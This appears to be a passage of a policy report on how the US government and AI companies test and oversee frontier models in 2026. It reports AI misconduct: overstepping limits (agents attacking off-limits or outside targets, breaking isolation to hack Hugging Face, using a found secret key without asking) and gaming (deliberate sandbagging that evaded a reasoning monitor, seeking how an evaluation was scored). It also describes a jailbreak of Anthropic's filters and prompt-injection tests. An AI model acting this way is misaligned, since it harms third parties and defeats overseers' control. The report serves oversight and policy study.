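Lutnick wrote in the letter, which Reuters obtained, that his reason was the risk of misuse by military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic believed the real trigger was the Amazon bypass, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence of it. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign spy could use a bypass to get past Fable's filters.

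The severity of the bypass depends on how much it added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. It also reports that all eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could already have obtained this particular result from a Chinese model.

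But the bypass was also evidence about Fable's filters. There was a more capable model behind them, and a method that got past the filters in a minor way might have led to a more serious bypass. Officials could reasonably have worried about that, although the thousands of hours of failed attempts to find a universal jailbreak make it less likely.

The public accounts also differ on what Amazon found. On June 12 Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit code that it acknowledged on June 30. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. A short technical summary from the government could have settled the question.

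Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead to action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can discover it

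By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because almost anyone could think of the technique, which the company described as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The draft does not yet specify how to combine the scores, and this case would be a good test of any method for doing so.

An export control was also a poor fit for the problem, because a bypass works equally well for an American criminal, whom the letter did not cover. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. If the aim was to close the gap in the filters, the government needed a fix from the company, which the new classifier provided. The controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry, but they also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems.

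The influence of CAISI's findings on the decision is harder to establish. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that another part of the Commerce Department handled that work and cited CAISI. He insisted that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

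Transformer gives CAISI a much smaller role and found that its tests had little influence, although the centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the models could do. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

All three accounts could be true. CAISI may have found the underlying model dangerous and its filters strong, and the officials who decided may have weighed the danger more heavily. It is unclear whether CAISI had reached its view of the old safeguards by June 12 or only during the later talks. CAISI published nothing on either model, so the public knows CAISI's verdict on Anthropic's safeguards only from Anthropic.

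### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on a limited basis on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and nobody has reported a legal order requiring it.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | June 9, to selected partners | June 9, to the public | June 26, to selected partners |
| Government action | Export licence requirement | Export licence requirement | Request to limit the launch |
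| First easing | June 26, for approved organisations | June 30 | By July 8 |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | June 30 | By July 8 |
| Approximate length | 18 days | 18 days | 12 days |

Axios reported that OpenAI called the government's review unsustainable. But OpenAI fared better than Anthropic in one respect, because it was holding back a product customers did not yet have, while Anthropic had to withdraw one they were already using. This is a practical argument for raising concerns before release.

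The GPT-5.6 decision left even less of a public record. The government published no finding to explain the delay or the later approval, so outsiders can't tell whether testers concluded that the model was safe, OpenAI changed it, or officials simply gave way. Transformer again describes CAISI's role as peripheral.

Kessler's testimony gives critics better evidence that the voluntary system has some force behind it. Much of the earlier evidence of pressure came from anonymous sources, but Kessler was a named official speaking on the record. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that any developer staying outside the June order's process had now seen that his bureau could "limit the dissemination of the models".

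### The halt to CAISI's public reports

According to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in the second week of June to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the executive order. The same people said that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

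They also described a contest over who should control testing. Cairncross and Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluations. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI in talks with the administration and publicly called for it to have more resources. David Sacks, then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation.

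White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together". She praised Cairncross's work but, in her published comments, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to CAISI.

The Journal's sources also said White House officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer separately reported that the Commerce Department removed the text from its website without explanation. The agreements seem to have stayed in effect, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* listed all three companies among CAISI's partners in July.

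The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that the halt mainly concerned American models. If it was meant to last only while agencies set up the new process, officials had less reason to continue it once they said in August that the framework was complete. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

### Changes of director and the White House's role

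In April, the White House removed the director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after he had held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

His successor was Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and the White House science office. Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, but gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director.

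An October plan then reportedly called for moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to CNA, a White House official explained the plan to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI. In November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, citing two former officials who withheld their names to protect current staff.

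The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force, the report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned, and continued American leadership. No named official has confirmed the new reporting line.

### Secrecy, publication and political pressure

Keeping some findings secret has clear benefits. A report that explained exactly how testers got past a model's filters would help others do the same, especially if it came out before the developer had fixed the problem. A developer may also share less if it expects every weakness to become public.

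By June 30, Anthropic had already described the general nature of the Amazon bypass and the new classifier that blocked it, so a one-page summary from CAISI would have told attackers little more. The summary could have covered how severe the flaws were, how much more help Fable gave than other models, and what CAISI thought of the safeguards. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness.

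Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison has limits, because nobody can use a crash-test report to make other people's cars less safe, but car buyers and manufacturers can check that agency's work. In June, neither Anthropic nor its customers could check the government's work. Anthropic said it had to infer the government's concern from a report it believed was the basis of the order.

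Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain such important decisions. He also worries that treating model safety as a national-security matter takes attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

Moving CAISI closer to the White House might have improved the June decisions. The centre had tested the models, but people with more access to the president seem to have decided what to do. A tester who took part in the discussions could have told them whether other models could do the same thing. But the tester would then report to people with political reasons to prefer one finding, especially about a company the administration is openly in dispute with.

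Critics of the move may be overestimating how much the Commerce Department protected CAISI. The centre still answered to the department when the White House removed Burns and reportedly stopped the centre's public reports. Rules on when a president can dismiss the director, or a duty to publish results after a set delay, would protect the centre's independence better than its placement in a particular department.

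### Bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a law on testing frontier models by early December 2026. The main proposals differ on who would test a model and who could stop its release.

| Proposal | Testing | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Writes CAISI into law; no duty on developers to submit models | None reported | House science committee approved it 29–0 in June |
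| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent audits by licensed organisations | Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Introduced November 10; in committee |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not reported | Government could block unsafe models | Reported in September |
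| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Federal role in testing | Not reported | Principles published October 7 |
| Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | NIST leads a process to test and verify models | Not reported | Proposed in July as part of a wider framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers' own tests and regular outside reviews | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Shared privately with members of Congress |

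The AI Security and Innovation Act has the broadest support. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with a Democrat and three other Republicans, and a week later the House Science Committee recorded no votes against it. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the centre will need about $100 million a year, five times what his bill would authorise, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

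The committee's version would establish the body inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish. But it would still come under the Secretary of Commerce and one of his under secretaries, both political appointees, so legal status alone would not stop a White House from pressuring its staff.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports, write rules and license the organisations that audit developers (summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If Anthropic's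 description of the Amazon bypass is accurate, officials would have struggled to meet that standard in June.

The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to making the June order compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or after substantially changing it. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, filling a gap left by the order's cyber-only threshold.

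Under Gottheimer's proposal, a developer could release a model if the government missed its review deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by default. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government's because they lack the capacity and security clearances, but his proposal depends on the NSA having enough of both.

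Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a court's approval to suspend a model. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

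The draft addresses the company's complaint that the June order lacked a transparent process based on technical facts. It would also make another such order very unlikely, because a risk of that size would be difficult to prove before anything has happened, particularly with a new kind of model. However, a judge could check the government's evidence without making it public, which would answer part of the argument for secrecy.

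State law is also in dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. Two days later, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for compulsory independent audits, safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to go further. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft had already lost most of its Democratic support over a similar override. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

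Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes Congress more likely to pass a bill requiring testing, but Trump could veto it. If every member voted, an override would need the support of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The bill to write CAISI into law is the most likely to avoid a veto, because the president's science adviser wants the centre to have more money, but it would not change who decides whether to release a model.

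## Government assessment and company self-assessment

Without a federal law on testing, the developer normally decides whether to release a model, and it relies mainly on its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic follow written safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability. Their assessments start earlier than the government's and cover more kinds of risk, but the people who run them work for a company that wants to sell the model.

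### How a company reaches its verdict

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models. Its two most important levels are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a High model in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without people.

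OpenAI's internal teams run benchmarks, experts supervise longer tests, and the company compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" to decide which level the model has reached. Staff then write a confidential report on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a public launch. The system card summarises the safeguards report but leaves out details that could help attackers.

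At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards while OpenAI is developing the model and using it internally. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the stored copies, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it widely. A government review of a nearly finished model comes too late to check the safeguards during most of this period.

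OpenAI had never placed a model at either of these cyber levels before 2026. It first treated a model as High in February and declared Astra Critical on September 1. It also had to replace many of its tests that year. Models had become too good at two of its tests for High cyber ability, and it dropped two of its three tests for Critical biological ability.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, label the hardest biology tests "ASL-4". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the set of protections a model needs, and ASL-4 is for more dangerous models. By June Anthropic was using terms that describe the abilities themselves. CB-1 means that a model can help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 means that it can help make new ones. Anthropic still uses the safety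 levels as names for the protections. The newer terms are clearer because they describe a model's abilities separately from those protections.

| | Government assessment | Company self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer provides, often including a version with fewer safeguards | Every version of the model, its written reasoning and records of its use |
| Time | Up to 30 days under the executive order; no announced limit under CAISI's agreements | From training until after release |
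| Classified knowledge | Weapons data and intelligence about attackers | Little, unless an agency shares it |
| Threats covered | Cyber for the NSA's threshold; CAISI also covers biology and chemistry | Cyber, biology, chemistry, AI self-improvement and misbehaviour by the model itself |
| Independence | No sales depend on the result, but politicians can interfere and the NSA may want the model for its own use | The company profits from the launch |
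| Publication | The NSA's judgements are classified, and CAISI's public reports have stopped | A system card in the company's own words |
| Consequences | Advice, requests to limit a release, or action by another agency | The company can retrain, restrict or delay the model |

### Astra and the Critical cyber level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

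Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead broke in through a different published flaw in the same software, which it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after that data ended. On this test, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

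OpenAI then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to attack. Human experts watched for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, although the experts later realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

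This is strong evidence about two difficult targets, but OpenAI's first condition refers to "many" systems. Irregular's outside tests were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for a lower level but chose the higher one, which suggests that a company won't always play down its model's abilities.

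Because of the decision, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. But the label had some commercial value, because security customers learned from it that Astra was unusually good at finding flaws.

OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. The launch depended more on a second judgement, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, than on the Critical label. OpenAI had a greater conflict of interest in judging the safeguards, because finding them inadequate would have stopped the launch. The published evidence that the safeguards work is fairly good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters check its answers. However, OpenAI chose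 the tests and decided how much remaining risk was acceptable. The government has not said whether the NSA agreed with either judgement.

### Biological thresholds

OpenAI placed Astra at the High level for biology but not the Critical level. The table shows the eight tests behind that decision, with Astra's best score on each. The last column counts refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

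| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | Not used |
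| Effects of changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | Not used |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | Not used |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | Not used |

Astra passed two of the four High tests on its actual answers and three when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI used the higher count, the more cautious choice, and applied the High label as a precaution. It said further laboratory trials might lead it to change the label.

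The Critical thresholds are harder to trust because OpenAI set them itself and then reported that its own model fell short. Three of the four tests were new ones that OpenAI designed, and it chose their thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that setting them was difficult. The margins are reassuring, since Astra was well below the threshold on all three new tests. It came closer on the older test, but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

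OpenAI also had good reasons to drop the two older tests. In one, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were. Some early versions of the model worked out from a label containing "single_true" that there was only one. OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts.

Government biologists could check the thresholds without access to the model. They could assess whether a score of 0.60 on a protein test is related to a person's ability to design a pathogen, and compare the answer with what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes. This would take much less time than a full evaluation and would address the part of OpenAI's method that outsiders find hardest to judge.

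Anthropic has had more trouble applying its thresholds. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The laboratory trial with beginners is little help in assessing that risk because a well-resourced group can hire trained scientists.

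The judgement also affected Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, placed it at CB-1 as well, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model with an older one saves time and is reasonable when the older model is well understood. But if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, the comparison could lead it to misjudge Opus 5 too. An outside review of the Mythos 5 decision would therefore have been useful for assessing both models.

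Anthropic also manages the risk by controlling who gets which version. According to its *System Card* (2026) of September 1, the company kept its June arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards on the public version.

### What outside testers contributed

Company documents showed more of CAISI's work before the spring of 2026. The Opus 4.5 card's table of contents lists a section on biological red-teaming with CAISI and another on testing by the British institute (Anthropic, November 2025). The Opus 4.6 card in February also included a section on CAISI's red-teaming. Transformer found that by the summer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable did not credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities.

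The British institute also tested Opus 5 on its cyber ranges. It found the model broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse, according to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. That fits Anthropic's own results, in which Opus 5 found software flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into working attacks.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test it. Altman later confirmed that the US administration had reviewed the model. But the outside test results in the main part of Astra's card come from the British institute and private organisations.

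| Tester | Subject | Result for Astra | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Attacks on systems outside the assigned task | Attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly | Simulated; Astra often suspected this |
| British institute | Reasoning that a monitor cannot read | Could do mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited time; no completed tests of Astra as an agent |
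| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing; Astra often mentioned that it was being tested |
| SecureBio | Virology questions | 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen | Excludes questions Astra refused |
| Irregular | Attacks on real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges | No success against fully hardened targets |
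| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | 8.5% of attacks worked within 15 attempts, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Used a fixed set of known attacks |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | Found none that met the severity criteria | OpenAI defined which behaviour counted as a violation |

The Astra card includes much more about what the British government found than about what the American government did. The missing American results don't prove that CAISI did little, because its findings may be classified, and the reported order to stop publishing may also have discouraged it from letting companies quote them.

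The British results also show why it helps to have someone other than the developer design the tests. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Astra never launched a substantial attack on that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. The British institute simulated a similar hacking test but made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. In 12% of those runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into a simulated open-source project.

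OpenAI opened the card with its own, more favourable findings and put the British result much further down. It gave no British figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers cannot tell from the card which model did better on that test. However, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that a test without failures does not prove that Astra is reliable in other situations.

Astra may have attacked in the British test because it had detected that the environment was simulated. The institute was still running experiments to test this explanation. It also noted that some other companies' models had wrongly identified parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems, so this explanation would be only partly reassuring.

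### Dependence in both directions

Testers need the developer's help as well as a copy of the model. Without that help, they might spend much of their limited time working out how a product is built. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, which CAISI used to learn how the system worked. CAISI later found new vulnerabilities in the released version, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), and outside evaluators worked with OpenAI's engineers to fix security problems as they found them.

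Small technical choices by the developer can also limit what testers learn. The British institute planned to read summaries of Astra's reasoning during its cyber tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long runs. Apollo Research could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra detected that it was being tested. OpenAI reports both problems in its card. Neither looks deliberate, but only OpenAI could have fixed them.

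Access to the chain of thought may not be enough in future to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra had done this without being told to, but concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if it did. If a future model did this, an agency with only a few weeks and less access than OpenAI would be even less likely to notice.

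Companies depend on the government for knowledge they cannot legally hold, as in the nuclear tests of Claude. They also benefit from its endorsement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, which covered the May agreements, quotes Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, describing "independent, rigorous measurement science" as essential to understanding frontier AI. A company that has let CAISI test its model can tell customers that the model has undergone this kind of testing.

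This endorsement is less trustworthy now that CAISI's reports have stopped. When a company quotes the centre, as Anthropic did in June, outsiders cannot check what the company leaves out. The British institute publishes some of its own findings, so readers can compare them with a company's account. CAISI could provide much of the same benefit by reserving the right to issue a short statement whenever a company cites its work.

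### Deeper knowledge and a greater conflict of interest

A developer knows more about its own model than any outside body can. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret access key and used it to read internal messages without asking. An outside tester would struggle to repeat this exercise because it requires a company's private records and code.

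Developers can also spend more on testing. Part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $300,000, or 2% of the roughly $15 million CAISI had for 2026. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find.

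This knowledge makes a company the best source on what its model can do. It is a worse judge of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it would lose sales from a delay while the public would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Competition adds to the pressure to release the model. This conflict of interest can also affect decisions that look purely technical, such as when to retire a test or where to set a threshold.

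Private evaluators only partly solve this problem, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and some also depend on its money. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would not depend on developers' money. But the government also has conflicts of interest, as the NSA's use of Mythos and the White House's dispute with Anthropic show. It is useful to have testers with different interests because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

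Outsiders can also examine the system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. A review like this can show that a company has left something out, but not that a reported score is wrong.

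### The White House Accord and state law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, would add checks inside the companies. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
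2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May. Microsoft had such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

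The board committee could make the biggest difference. In the process OpenAI describes for Astra, an internal group advised the company's leaders, who decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Directors who hear from the auditors separately are better placed to question such a decision. But they still have a duty to the company, and none of the four layers gives a government agency a say in the decision.

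The third layer is narrow, because an auditor who confirms that a company followed its procedures has not shown that its thresholds are right or that its tests would catch a dangerous ability. The outside tests of Astra went further because the British institute and Irregular examined the model itself. A good audit would need to check the company's procedures and examine the model, and the auditor would need more than the three days that Apollo Research had.

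The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

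California's law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework or mislead the public about it. But the company still writes the framework, sets the thresholds and chooses the tests, and the law does not require an independent audit. A developer could therefore comply by following a weak framework.

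## Monitoring after release

Neither a company's tests nor a government review can cover everything a model will do once customers have it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce about ten cases daily.

The model's surroundings also change after release, for example when a developer connects it to email or payment systems. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found some of its vulnerabilities only after release.

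Methods for monitoring a model in use are less settled than methods for testing it. A March report by NIST (2026), which drew on three CAISI workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods as basic as field studies and incident monitoring.

Models can also cause trouble before release. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The three incidents described below also came from agents that a company was training or testing. A government review of a nearly finished model would probably have come too late to prevent them.

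### How the government learns of trouble

The government learns about incidents most directly from company reports. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should report cyber incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and voluntarily send AI-specific details to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

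The guidance introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which stop short of an incident but create a foreseeable risk of one.

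This category is useful because cyber rules may not cover a model that submits a form on the wrong website, since the model has not hacked anything. But the definition leaves out agents that act on an attacker's instructions. If a company had to report a hijacked agent at all, it would have to report it as an ordinary cyber incident.

NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer incidents so that it covers more of the period after an AI model's release, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyber incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that AI agents may fail faster than human responders can react.

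An affected agency can also notice a problem from its own records. This works best when an AI agent breaks something or gets into a private account. An agent's visit to a public page is harder to notice because it may look like anyone else's.

Law enforcement is a third route. The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning the organisations at risk "from days to hours and from hours to minutes", according to FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*. Executive Order 14409 also tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main computer-crime law generally requires intent, so prosecution suits a criminal with a hacking tool better than a company whose agent unintentionally went out of bounds during a test.

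The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities was due by July 2, but it is unclear whether it is operating. Under the Federal Register text, its voluntary members are meant to avoid duplicating each other's scans, confirm reported flaws and decide which patches come first. This could help a bank whose software has a flaw that a new model can exploit, but the clearinghouse is not for reporting that a model has misbehaved.

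| Channel | What it covers | Recipient | Deadline | State of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance | Control incidents and near-misses, mainly in training and testing | CAISI and the NSA | None; public disclosure "as early as feasible" | Published October 16; number of reports unknown |
| Demand from the Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving a company's models | The Force and those affected | Immediately | Announced October 9; officials were still designing the process in mid-October |
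| Affected agencies | Problems they detect on their own systems | CISA or the police | None specific to AI | Operating |
| Law enforcement | Suspected crimes | The FBI and prosecutors | None for companies; the FBI aims to warn those at risk within hours or minutes | Operating |
| Clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities | A group led by the Treasury | None in the order | Due July 2; unclear whether it operates |

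State law adds some binding duties. Under California's frontier AI law, for example, a large developer could face a penalty for failing to report incidents as promised in its published safety framework.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the benchmark-hosting company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

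In an investigation published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

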